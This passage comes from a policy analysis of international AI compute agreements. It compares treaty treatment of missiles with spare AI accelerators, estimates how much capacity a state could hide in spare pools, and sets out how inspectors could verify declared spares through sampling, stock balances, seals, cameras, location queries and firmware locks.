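Moscow replied that it had not violated the treaty, because the missiles had changed owners before the treaty took effect. This defence fits the treaty's wording if the dates are right. East Germany told the United States that the Soviet Union had transferred the missiles in 1985, two years before the signing, which would mean they no longer belonged to the Soviet Union by 1987. An earlier report in the Los Angeles Times (1990) dated their move into Czechoslovakia and East Germany to 1984 and 1985, but said only that ownership "apparently" passed to East Berlin at some point. An inspector who found the missiles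 at an East German base could not have determined their legal status by looking at them.

The United States had itself relied on ownership during the negotiations. West Germany had 70 Pershing 1 missiles in the banned range, and the Soviet Union wanted them dismantled. The United States argued that it didn't own them, and the dispute ended only when West Germany volunteered to destroy them. Bulgaria and Slovakia still had SS-23 missiles in 1997 and had apparently turned down an American request to destroy them. The INF Treaty did not require them to do so.

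Vendor-held spares could create the same problem with much less effort. If a treaty required each state to declare the accelerators its companies own, an operator could sell 4,000 boxed H100s to a service company based in a non-member state shortly before the declaration, with a contract to buy them back on demand. The boxes would stay on the same shelves, but the state would no longer have to declare them. A treaty that counted accelerators by location would still include them, though it would miss any depot in a non-member state.

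New START dealt with foreign storage by banning both sides from basing strategic weapons outside their own territory. A similar rule for accelerators would be hard to accept, because companies keep spares near customers in many countries. A treaty could probably require at most that an owner, or anyone with a contractual right to call on a part, report what it has stored in non-member states.

### Where accelerators differ from weapons

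An extra missile adds little to a force that has no launcher for it, so New START could limit launchers and leave missiles uncapped. The closest equivalent for an accelerator is a server slot with power, cooling and a network connection. If negotiators limited those slots and counted every slot as full, as START I did with launchers, hot spares would count and boxed spares could safely go uncounted.

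This would work better than New START in one respect. Spare missiles add to the damage a force can do, because a launcher can be reloaded and fired again. A spare accelerator can only go into a slot after the old one comes out, so having more spares doesn't increase the slot's capacity.

But slots are easy to add. A missile silo requires a large excavation, and START I counted a new one from the time its concrete was poured, or a year after digging began. By contrast, 4,000 H100s need about four megawatts by Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion. An ordinary industrial building might have that much power, and the chips could also be divided among several buildings. A limit on slots would therefore depend on the parties' ability to find small data centers, which current searches mostly miss.

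Boxed accelerators resemble CFE's stored tanks more closely than START's missiles, because both the accelerators and the tanks can be put into use without any part that is hard to get. But only a fence distinguished CFE's stored tanks from active ones. A fence can't separate spares from active accelerators inside a rack, where Meta's preferred layout keeps most of its spares, so these hot spares would have to count as active. If a treaty set a lower ceiling for active units, only cold spares would be exempt from it, which would penalise operators who keep their reserve installed.

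Frequent replacement causes a bigger problem for CFE's movement rules. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators that replaces 5% a year uses about 14 spares a day, so the ten items a storage site could release without notice would be gone within a day. About 575 more accelerators would fail during a 42-day notice period. CFE's rules were also designed for cases where the same tank would return to storage, whereas a spare accelerator stays in the cluster to replace a broken one.

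Its allowance for decommissioned weapons is easier to apply to accelerators. A one percent allowance would cover 1,000 accelerators in that fleet, about as many as fail in 73 days, which is plenty of time to return parts under warranty. The MIRI draft has no such allowance.

A separate ceiling on spares, like START I's, would work poorly for accelerators because operators need such different numbers of them. The fleet of 100,000 needs about 460 cold spares with 30-day resupply, but about 15,300 if its model is discontinued. A cap low enough to restrain an operator with resupply would leave one with a discontinued model short of spares, while a cap that met the higher need would let the operator with resupply hold more than 30 times what it needs. CFE's duty to explain unusually high numbers would be more practical, since an operator could explain that its model had been discontinued.

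The INF approach fits only an agreement to eliminate advanced accelerators altogether. If an agreement allows any to run, some will break and need replacing, and a ban on spares would encourage operators to install all their spares and report them as working.

Given these differences, New START's identifiers and notices would suit accelerators best, because they track each item whether it is in use or in storage, so nobody has to decide which accelerators are spares. Accelerators would require many more notices than missiles. If all of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation were H100s and 5% failed each year, operators would replace about 2,200 a day. Diplomats couldn't exchange that many notices by hand, but companies already track hardware by serial number and could send updates automatically. With a five-day deadline, the register for the 100,000-accelerator fleet would be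 at most about 70 replacements out of date, compared with more than 1,200 under the MIRI draft's 90-day updates.

Companies would object to handing over serial numbers and depot addresses, because these could reveal their customers and expansion plans. New START protected similar information by barring each side from publishing identifiers, site diagrams or facility coordinates unless both agreed.

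Tracking accelerators does not limit their number. Without a reliable cap on slots, a state could lawfully stockpile as many boxed accelerators as it liked. A treaty meant only to provide transparency could allow this. A treaty that limits computing capacity would have to add CFE's overall ceiling, applied to every accelerator in or out of service, without CFE's lower ceiling for active units.

A system of compute declarations would also need a complete first count. The parties to New START exchanged their initial data within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, but they had already spent 15 years reporting to each other under START I. No state has a comparable record of its accelerators. A chip left out of the first register would never trigger a notice, however quickly the parties reported changes to the rest.

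## How a spare pool could hide capacity

A state gains from leaving accelerators out of the first register only if it can later put them to work. How long that takes depends on how fully assembled they are. Ten thousand chips have the same rating in H100-equivalents whether they are loose or in finished racks, but the racks might be running within weeks, while the loose chips would first need servers.

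### From a box to a working cluster

The smallest item in a storeroom is a bare module, a single accelerator with its memory on a small card. To work, it needs a board that powers it and links it to its neighbours, an ordinary processor to load programs and data, network cards and a cooling system. An eight-GPU board links its own accelerators but supplies little else on that list. A technician can fit the board into an empty server of the matching model, if the owner has one. Owners are left with empty servers when boards fail. They can also buy more, and a server without accelerators wouldn't appear in a register of AI chips.

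A rack-scale tray is closer to a working machine because it already has host processors and network cards, but it relies on its rack for power, coolant and the fast links to other GPUs. In Vera Rubin, the NVIDIA generation after Blackwell, a tray plugs into the rack as it slides in, and its only other connections are two liquid hoses, according to StorageReview. Hashrate Index, a trade blog, says swapping a tray takes about five minutes.

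According to NVIDIA, a complete Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs, 36 ordinary processors, network cards and the switches that link the GPUs. It still needs a building with enough power, a liquid cooling loop, a network connecting it to the other racks and a floor that can bear about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes).

Published assembly times differ, though most seem to come from NVIDIA's claims. For a tray of the previous generation, StorageReview gives about 100 minutes and Tom's Hardware gives two and a half hours of manual work. For a Vera Rubin tray, NVIDIA claims one minute, while Tom's Hardware reports up to five minutes using robots.

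These are factory times, so they don't matter to someone who already has finished trays. For someone who doesn't, labour is still a small obstacle. Ten thousand GPUs fill 2,500 trays of four. At 100 minutes per tray, 20 workers could assemble the trays in about 26 eight-hour days if they had all the other parts.

Installing a full rack takes about two hours, down from two days, according to Hashrate Index. Wccftech reports the same two figures but credits the tray's new mounting system. Ten crews could install 139 racks, with 10,000 GPUs, in 28 hours of work at two hours per rack, or in four weeks at two days per rack. Neither estimate includes networking the racks together or testing them, so CoreWeave's "within weeks" is probably a better guide to the whole process.

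The network alone is a large purchase. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a reference design in which 8,192 GPUs need 292 switches, or one for every 28 GPUs. At that ratio, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need about 350 switches. The racks also have to be close together, because the copper cables between them work only up to about three metres and the optical cables to the first layer of switches reach about 50 metres.

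Power needs grow in a similar way. By the same authors' estimate, 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts on their own and about 150 with the other server parts and the switches. Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' records could help expose a hidden data center, because it needs so many specialised components. An owner that stockpiled only accelerators would have to buy everything else later, possibly while other states were watching the suppliers.

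| Stored item | What it already includes | What it still needs | How close it is to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare module | One accelerator and its memory | Board, host processor, network cards, power, cooling | A part |
| Eight-GPU board | Eight linked accelerators | A matching server, then power, cooling and a network | A part, unless empty servers are available |
| Rack-scale tray | Four GPUs, host processors, network cards | A slot in a compatible rack | Minutes from use if a slot is free, otherwise a part |
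| Complete rack | 72 GPUs, processors and the links between them | Powered building, liquid cooling, network to other racks | Hours to weeks from use in a ready building |

The number of free slots limits how many spare trays a state could bring into use quickly. Complete racks don't have this limit, and of all cold stock they are the closest to ready compute. They are also the form most likely to be new stock awaiting power rather than spares.

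A single eight-GPU server can run many existing AI models without being part of a cluster, so a state with boards and matching servers could add capacity for running models even if it had no switches. Training a large model is harder without the full network.

### Ways to leave accelerators out of the accounts

Suppose a state has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and wants to keep 10,000 of them, or 1%, for purposes the agreement forbids. Most ways to do this resemble things operators already do for good reasons.

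The most direct way to hide capacity is to leave a store of spares undeclared. Ten thousand H100s make 1,250 eight-GPU boards, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse. The state would have to set them aside before the first count, because an agreement that tracked new chips from the factory would make it hard to build up the store afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if this tracking works, inspectors have to search for hidden capacity only when an agreement begins. The store would leave traces in sales and customs records, and in the memories of the people who moved it.

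Koopmanschap and Barten also use production figures to set a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, at about a million chips, the number they expect to remain without a known owner. This bound fits smuggled chips better than spares, because a large cloud company's spares are among the chips that researchers have already traced to an owner. An outsider would need to know such a company's total very precisely to notice that it had left some out of its declaration. An estimate with a 5% margin of error would leave room for 50,000 missing accelerators in this fleet, five times as many as the state wants to hide.

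The store could also be inside a declared data center. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that AI data centers have no hidden rooms for undeclared clusters. If the state ever ran the accelerators in such a room, their heat and electricity use would blend with those of the declared machines, and satellite images would show only a building that was already declared.

A state could instead declare the accelerators as spares and keep far more of them than failures justify. With a 5% replacement rate, the fleet needs about 4,300 cold spares if resupply takes 30 days and about 12,600 if it takes 90. An operator could therefore justify more than 8,000 surplus accelerators with one false statement about delivery times. This method leaves the clearest trace, because the pool is in the register and anyone can compare it with the number of parts used. It helps the state only if spares are exempt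 from the agreement's limits or if the state plans to leave the agreement suddenly.

Operators could also write off working chips as failed. They replace about 50,000 of the fleet's accelerators a year, so a state that reported 60,000 failures would hide 10,000 working chips a year. The number of failures varies randomly by only a few hundred, so the extra 10,000 would be obvious to anyone who knew the true failure rate. But few outsiders know it, and the published figures discussed earlier would support replacement rates anywhere from below 4% to 17% a year, so a reported 6% would look unremarkable.

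A vendor that tested returned parts might notice how many of them still worked, though operators sometimes remove working machines in good faith. An operator would gain nothing from false write-offs under the MIRI draft, which counts broken chips until their certified destruction.

An operator could run secret work on hot spares and report them as idle without assembling any hardware. In the layout that performs best in Meta's model, eight of the 72 GPUs in each working rack are spares, so racks with 90,000 GPUs would have 10,000 spares, with power, cooling and network already connected. But the spares are scattered across the racks, and a secret job would have to give them up whenever the main job needed a replacement. Running them would also slow the declared work, because the other 64 GPUs in each rack normally use the spares' share of the power. A rack's power reading might therefore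 not reveal the secret job, but the job would leave traces in network traffic and scheduling logs.

Hot spares in a declared cluster would appear in a chip register, so a state using them to hide capacity would be misreporting how it uses its accelerators, which even a complete register can't show.

A state that kept spare parts at a vendor or in another country would depend on someone else's cooperation. It would need a contract giving it access to the parts, and the vendor's own accounts would record them. Bringing the parts home would produce accurate shipping records unless someone falsified them, as smugglers have done on a large scale. CNAS (2025), a report from a US security think tank, cites one order for servers with 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, and describes sellers who relabelled shipments as tea or toys. Singapore arrested three people over the suspected diversion of servers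 worth $390 million. At the first order's price of $50,000 per H100, those servers would have held about 7,800 H100s. Investigators and reporters discovered these cases, which suggests that large movements leave traces, but the record does not include the cases they missed.

Finally, the state could spread the accelerators over many stores, each below the size that requires a declaration. It would need 667 stores at 15 loose H100s per store, or 1,250 stores at one eight-GPU board per store. A second board would bring a store to 16 H100-equivalents, and the MIRI draft is unclear about whether a store of exactly that size must be declared.

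This method works poorly with newer hardware. One Rubin GPU has a processing performance of about 139,000 in the draft's unit (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits), based on the 4-bit training speed that Hashrate Index lists. The limit for an exempt store is 253,440, so a store could hold one of these GPUs but not a tray of four.

*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that MIRI added the 1,280-gigabyte memory limit to the draft out of concern that small sites could also train a model together without moving their chips. A simulator based on published training experiments suggested that the limit would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many sites. At frontier scale, MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one for setup and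 maintenance. A technician might report the operation, or an inspector might follow a network connection from one site to the others.

These traces appear only once the sites are running. A locked room with one boxed board needs no technician or network connection. But 1,250 rooms need leases, keys and someone who knows where they all are, so this is probably the most laborious way to hide 10,000 accelerators.

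### What 10,000 uncounted accelerators could do

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A training run never reaches a chip's full rated speed, and the share it achieves is called utilization. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s perform:

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 operations per second

They would reach 10^24 operations in just under three days. The draft also requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 operations, which the same cluster would pass in 42 minutes. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, which the draft's cost estimates assume, it would reach 10^24 in a little over a day.

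A hidden cluster that ran for only three days would avoid most of the upkeep that a longer run would need. At the interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, 10,000 GPUs would have about 14 interruptions in that time, which a small crew with a few spares could handle.

A training run of 10^24 operations is below frontier scale. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many. The hidden cluster could perform that many in 12 days. In a year it could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, more than 120 times the limit.

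Other proposals set the limit much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten list a limit of 10^25 operations for a plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The hidden cluster would reach that in 29 days. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals prohibit runs above 10^27 operations, which the cluster would take eight years to reach. An uncounted 1% is therefore a serious problem for the MIRI draft but a small one for an agreement that forbids only the largest runs.

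### How small a facility outsiders can find

Before training anything, the state would have to switch the accelerators on somewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated in July 2026 that outsiders can still find most undisguised facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. They reason mainly from cooling, since all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat.

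| Running facility | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | How common that equipment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare on buildings this small: 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Also used by hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
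| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 megawatt | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have packaged units |
| Any number in boxes | None | None | Nothing to distinguish it from other storage |

A facility for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers looks out of place beside a building that small. All the equipment for 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container.

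The 10-megawatt limit comes mostly from one test of software that recognises data centers in satellite images. The software, by Joshua Clymer, found every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four small facilities are too few to establish where detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think deliberate concealment could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though with difficulty at the upper end.

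Electricity records help even less with small data centers. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for analysts to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and a facility near that threshold would also blend in with millions of ordinary business customers.

Satellites can detect power and heat rather than H100-equivalents, and the power needed per H100-equivalent is changing. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt. Teague and colleagues estimate 1.5 kilowatts for H100 clusters, so a 10-megawatt site would hold only about 6,700 H100-equivalents rather than 10,000. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site with the same power could hold more H100-equivalents. If a future chip needed a quarter of the power for the same work, a site for 40,000 H100-equivalents would look like one for 10,000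 today.

Cooling equipment is also changing. NVIDIA designed Vera Rubin for cooling water at 45°C, warm enough that a site can release its heat through dry coolers, without chillers. A large site would still need rows of fans outside, but software trained to find chillers and cooling towers might not recognise them.

None of these methods can find the accelerators while they are in boxes, and the three-day run leaves little time to find them once they are switched on. Before the run finished, a satellite would have to photograph the site, and an analyst would have to notice it and convince a government to act. Outsiders would have a better chance of noticing the building beforehand, because a 10-megawatt hall with its own cooling plant takes months to build. They could ask what it was for while it was still empty.

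A state could avoid building a new hall by dividing the accelerators among ten one-megawatt sites, each with the kind of cooling a hospital has. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could do a large run together. The ten sites would have only 1,000 each, so the run would probably be less efficient and take longer than three days.

### Why small omissions matter more after deep cuts

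Some agreements might require states to destroy most of their accelerators instead of monitoring how they use them. Suppose a state declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, keeps another 50,000 secret and then destroys 90% of what it declared. The agreement leaves it 100,000, but it really has 150,000. It has kept the equivalent of 15% of its declared stock instead of 10%, which is 50% more than the agreement allows. (If the hidden 5% is a share of the true total, the state keeps 14.5%.)

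The hidden stock stays the same size while the legal stock shrinks, so its relative importance grows with the size of the cut:

| Share of declared stock that the state may keep | Excess if it hid 1% | Excess if it hid 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 100% | 500% |

The two figures at the top of the table are percentages of the declared stock, and the excess is a percentage of what the state may keep. To hold the excess to 10% after a 90% cut, the other parties would have to find all but 1% of the accelerators before the destruction began. An ordinary cold stock is about as large as that 1%, so an agreement that omitted boxed spares by oversight could miss the target without any party cheating.

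Cutting a fleet also creates surplus spares. The fleet of 1,000,000 had about 4,300 cold spares for 30-day resupply, but the 100,000 accelerators that remain need only about 460. Unless the agreement also covers stored spares, the state legally keeps some 3,800 accelerators that it no longer needs for repairs, nearly 4% of its remaining fleet. If the agreement required the destruction of the chips alone, the state might also have empty servers and racks in which to install them.

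### Reasons to think spares are a minor risk

Hoarding accelerators is expensive. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending a proposed US–China deal on AI chips, puts the price of an H100 at $40,000 and the fall in the price of computing at about 30% a year. Ten thousand H100s would cost $400 million at that price. If they sat in boxes for three years, the same computing capacity would then cost about $137 million to buy new. A company that wanted to make money would install or sell them.

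This argument is strong for companies in an open market but weaker for a state under an agreement. The price falls because manufacturers keep selling better chips. If an agreement capped production or tracked every new chip, the state couldn't buy replacements in secret, and its old stock would be worth keeping. Better algorithms could also make the stock more useful over time, since Scher and colleagues expect models trained with 10^24 operations to become more capable as methods improve.

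A spare pool is also small beside a frontier project. Teague and colleagues take 100,000 H100-equivalents as the scale of a frontier training run, ten times the 10,000 in the hidden 1%, and the largest data center Epoch has identified has about 1.1 million. If a state may still train large models on its declared accelerators, another 10,000 hardly change what it can do. They matter more if the agreement has stopped large-scale training everywhere else, because the state then competes only with others that have hidden clusters.

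Scattered spares would be even less useful. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used proper AI chips. MIRI takes decentralized training more seriously, but its simulator extrapolates to sizes that nobody has tried. The 0.1% figure is weak evidence about what a state could do if it had no other option, because it comes from people who were free to use a normal data center.

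Other ways to get hidden compute may be easier. Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater data centers are an unlikely choice, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs, such as unplugging and reseating network parts. They think a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier to use, since deliveries and staff would attract little attention there. A state might also run forbidden work on declared accelerators that inspectors monitored poorly, without having to hide any hardware.

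But a state with a disguised building would still need accelerators to put in it. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret plant couldn't make frontier AI chips today. Smuggling is possible, as the CNAS cases show, but the sellers and shippers involved may reveal it. The state would need neither a secret plant nor smuggling if it used accelerators that its own companies had bought openly before the agreement and stored as spares for real clusters.

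## How inspectors could check declared spares

A state's declaration lists an address and a serial number for each spare, so an inspector can go to the shelf and look for it. Keeping the record accurate is harder, because chips fail, boxes move and new stock arrives every day.

### Counting and sampling

Inspectors don't have to open every box. Suppose a share d of the accelerators on a store's list is missing, and an inspector picks n serial numbers at random and asks to see each one. The chance of finding at least one gap is about:

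1 − (1 − d)^n

If 5% of the declared boards are missing, 59 checks give an inspector a 95% chance of finding a gap. The same chance takes 298 checks if 1% are missing, and 2,995 if 0.1% are missing. These numbers are the same for any large store. A small store needs fewer checks, because each box the inspector checks leaves fewer places where a gap could be. For example, if five boards are missing from a store of 500, which is 1%, 225 checks are enough.

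Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, expects one inspector to verify at least 1,000 chips a year. At that pace, one inspector would need less than four months for 298 checks and three years for 2,995. Shavit's inspectors would also read each chip's activity log and look for signs of tampering, so checking boxed spares against a list should be faster.

Some mismatches will be innocent, because serial numbers go out of date between updates. The MIRI draft's 90-day updates could leave about 1,230 outdated serial numbers in a fleet of 100,000, and a sample of 298 would then turn up three or four mismatches. With five-day updates, the same sample would usually turn up none.

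A matching label also doesn't prove that the box holds a real accelerator. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to ship servers to China illegally and show inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that equipment works, and suggest checking serial numbers first and then getting a cryptographic reply from the powered-on chip. For boxed spares, that would require a test bench in or near the storeroom. If inspectors recognised only half of the dummies they checked, they would need about 600 checks to be as effective as the 298 above.

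Inspectors should also check that the accelerators they find at a declared site are on the operator's list, to catch any that the operator did not declare. In the scheme Baker describes, they count the chips in server rooms, search rooms that supposedly hold none, and watch the exits so that nobody can move chips out of a room before inspectors reach it.

Sampling a declared store cannot reveal an undeclared one. If a state keeps 10,000 accelerators at an address that isn't on its list, inspectors could open every declared box and find nothing missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had this problem in Iraq, where its early inspections concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons program in the 1980s. According to Baker, the agency has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear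 facilities in four states. In three of them it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War.

Inspectors would probably need similar sources to find an undeclared store of accelerators. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews relatively simple, with precedents in other fields, but they caution that success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

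### The stock balance

A count describes a store on one day. To connect it to the next count, inspectors can use a stock balance:

opening stock + receipts + removals − installations − shipments − certified destruction = closing stock

Receipts are accelerators that arrive from outside, removals are those that technicians take out of racks and bring to the store, and shipments are those that leave for a vendor or another site. Suppose the operator of a million accelerators starts a month with 4,300 in its stores (the monthly figures are invented). During the month it receives 4,200 new ones, moves 4,200 failed ones from racks to the stores, and installs 4,200 from the stores. It also ships 3,900 failed units to vendors and destroys 300 in front of an inspector. The stores should again hold 4,300. If inspectors find 4,100, the operator has to explain what happened to the other 200.

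If operators may scrap accelerators without showing them to anyone, inspectors can't use the balance to detect the false write-offs described earlier, because the number of spares on record would still match the number on the shelves. Inspectors could only judge whether the number of reported failures was plausible.

With 1,000,000 accelerators and a 5% annual replacement rate, inspectors would expect 50,000 failures a year. Chance would typically change that number by only about 220, the square root of 50,000. But if the true failure rate could be 20% higher or lower than assumed, the expected number could be anywhere from 40,000 to 60,000. That uncertainty of 10,000 in either direction is about 45 times the chance variation. The problem is worse for larger fleets, because uncertainty about the rate grows in proportion to the fleet, while chance variation grows only with its square root.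 For a fleet of 10,000, with 500 expected failures, the same 20% is 100 accelerators and chance variation is about 22.

The uncertainty may be greater than 20%. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications that found about 0.45% were physically replaced each year. That measured rate is less than a tenth of the 5% assumed here. But it amounts to about five GPUs a year, so a single year's count could easily be half or twice the long-run average. Replacement rates may also differ in clusters with heavier workloads or newer hardware. If 0.45% were the true rate for the fleet of a million, an operator that claimed 5% could hide 45,500 accelerators a year among its reported failures.

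### A failed unit for every new one

An agreement could require operators to surrender each failed accelerator before they receive its replacement. Each operator's total would then stay the same whatever the failure rate, so inspectors would not have to estimate failures. An operator that lied about a failure would gain nothing, because it would have to give up a working accelerator to get another.

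Inspectors would need to check that each surrendered unit was a genuine accelerator with the right serial number, to rule out replicas, but they wouldn't need to decide whether it had failed. After a year, they would have counted about 50,000 surrendered units, enough to estimate the fleet's replacement rate to within about 1%. Testing a few hundred of them would show whether operators were returning many working chips.

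Under the "advance replacement" contracts described earlier, the customer gets the new part before returning the old one. Requiring the return first would delay repairs if the failed part had to reach the vendor before the new one shipped. An operator could avoid most of the delay by keeping approved replacements on site, in a locked cage under camera surveillance. A technician would put the failed board in the cage and take out a new one, and the vendor could collect the old boards later.

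If technicians replace a whole tray, the one they send back to the vendor may contain one failed accelerator and three working ones. The operator receives a full tray in return, and the vendor gains three working accelerators. The register would have to track individual chips, and vendors would have to keep their own stock balances. Otherwise, uncounted accelerators would build up at repair companies.

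Owners will be unable to hand over some accelerators, such as those destroyed in a fire. Shavit suggests an investigation if an owner reports that many chips are lost or destroyed beyond recognition. An agreement could allow a small number of such losses. But even if only 1% of failed units were exempt, the operator of a million accelerators could report 500 a year as lost or destroyed without handing them over.

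### Seals, cameras and guarded stores

If inspectors count 100 boards in a crate and close it with a tamper-evident seal, they can rely on that count at the next visit as long as the seal is intact and nobody has cut into the crate.

The operator could keep about a week's supply of spares on an open shelf and the rest in separately sealed crates. Inspectors would then have to recount only the shelf and any crates that staff had opened. The fleet of 100,000 accelerators uses about 14 spares a day at a 5% replacement rate, so 96 of its 458 cold spares would go on the shelf and the other 362 in crates. A single seal on the storeroom door would be useless because technicians would break it every morning.

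Cameras can monitor spares between visits. Avellar and Grunewald point to the IAEA's surveillance cameras, which sit in tamper-indicating housings. For AI hardware, they suggest placing each camera in view of another and storing a cryptographic credential in each, so that inspectors can confirm which device the footage came from. They warn that a cheat could replace a live feed with AI-generated video. One safeguard, already used in nuclear verification, combines cameras with laser scanners that detect movement across a virtual boundary, so that a cheat would have to fool several independent sensors at once.

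Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if states gave them access. Inspectors would find boxed spares easier to watch than working clusters, because few people need to enter a storeroom and cameras there wouldn't record anything about how a company trains its models.

Inspectors can also test a store without visiting it. Avellar and Grunewald propose a "random return request" for US export controls, in which officials choose a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby embassy or trade office. This suits cold spares because nobody has to take them out of a working server. A chip that arrives on time was probably in the country, but it may not have been in its declared storeroom. To use these requests, a treaty would need offices that all parties trusted, and it would have to exempt the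 requests from the 14-day transfer rule.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections and return requests as highly effective and remote video as moderately effective. These ratings are their judgments, not test results, and return requests are still untried in export control.

### What an unpowered chip cannot report

A location query measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. The server sends a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

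According to Avellar and Grunewald, researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and NVIDIA is developing its own, reportedly for Blackwell chips first. A network of servers to send the queries would cost an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Scher and Thiergart identify key theft as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted a chip's key could use it to answer the queries from somewhere else.

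A chip without power can't receive the challenge or sign a reply. Avellar and Grunewald therefore consider the method of little use for chips in transit or in warehouses. A chip that doesn't answer could be a boxed spare, but it could also be broken, stolen or running in a secret cluster without an outside connection.

Location queries could still help with spares by reducing the number of chips inspectors have to look for. If 99% of a million accelerators responded from their declared sites, inspectors could concentrate on the other 10,000. An agreement could require every chip to respond unless it was in a listed storage site or repair shop, where inspectors could check for it by hand.

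Activity reports have a similar limit, because a boxed chip would record nothing while it was off. Shavit proposes firmware (software built into the chip) that would log a fingerprint of the chip's memory at random times, and inspectors could read that log later. If a cold spare really had stayed in its box since leaving the factory, its log should contain only entries from factory tests.

Such logs might be even more useful for hot spares. Suppose an operator secretly ran 10,000 supposedly idle spares for three days. If each chip logged a snapshot every ten days on average, as in Shavit's example, about 26% of the spares would have a snapshot from the secret run. Inspectors who checked ten spares at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such snapshot. They would then have to compare it with the operator's declared jobs, because the spare may have legitimately replaced a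 failed chip.

This result assumes that the logging firmware exists and that nobody has disabled it. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually give the clearest view of how chips are used, but they see unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges.

### Locks that keep spares inert

A firmware lock could make an uncounted spare useless, though it wouldn't reveal the spare. The chip would not run until it received a signed license for its serial number, and the inspectorate would issue that license only after the operator surrendered the failed unit. Someone could still move the spare, but would have to bypass the lock to use it without a license.

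Parts of such a system already exist. Baker and colleagues note that some security features built into AI chips are common, partly because they protect against hackers. One is secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. Shavit mentions that NVIDIA used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs.

Locking a chip against a government is much harder than locking it against ordinary customers. A state that kept a locked chip in a storeroom for years would have plenty of time to attack it. Shavit reports that hardware security experts generally believe unlimited physical access is enough to defeat a chip's protections. An operator might also install older approved firmware without the lock, unless the chip blocked such downgrades. The spares a state could most easily leave out of a first register would be those bought before the agreement, which would probably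 have no lock.

Operators could add external devices to older chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that developers could design and test one version of a secure add-on processor in less than two years, then retrofit it to existing chips. The proposed processor could control which other chips an accelerator communicated with, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. The ten methods that Avellar and Grunewald think could be ready within about a year include location queries but no activation lock.

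A licensing system would also give whoever controlled it the power to stop repairs in another country. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest that several parties approve each enforcement action. For spares, the safer default might be to issue licenses automatically once a failed unit was in the cage, so that no single government could withhold them during a dispute.

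For now, locks are better used in addition to counting than in place of it. A state that relied on locks alone would have no warning if another state learned to break them.

### Idle and working chips in the same rack

Hot spares are in declared racks, so inspectors don't need to search for them or seal them. Inspectors do need to know whether the spares are idle, but a power meter on the rack may not show this, because in Meta's preferred layout the working GPUs use the spares' share of the power.

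A meter on each tray would be more informative, since the four spare trays should use very little power while the other 32 use a lot. Meta's modelled cluster would need 36,864 meters. Inspectors would also need to know which trays were spare at any given time, because a spare that replaces a failed tray starts working immediately. Tray-level readings could also reveal more about the operator's training methods.

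Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to identify what a chip is doing from its power use when the operator is trying to deceive inspectors, though access to some of the operator's code might help. For a hot spare, inspectors have the easier task of telling whether the chip is busy or idle. But even an honest operator's spares may be busy with self-tests or low-priority jobs.

Network traffic may be better evidence. Chips running a secret training job have to exchange data, while an idle spare should send little beyond status messages. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips so that it can be analyzed confidentially. Some taps could be added to existing clusters, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. None has been tested enough against a determined state.

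### What a 14-day wait would cost

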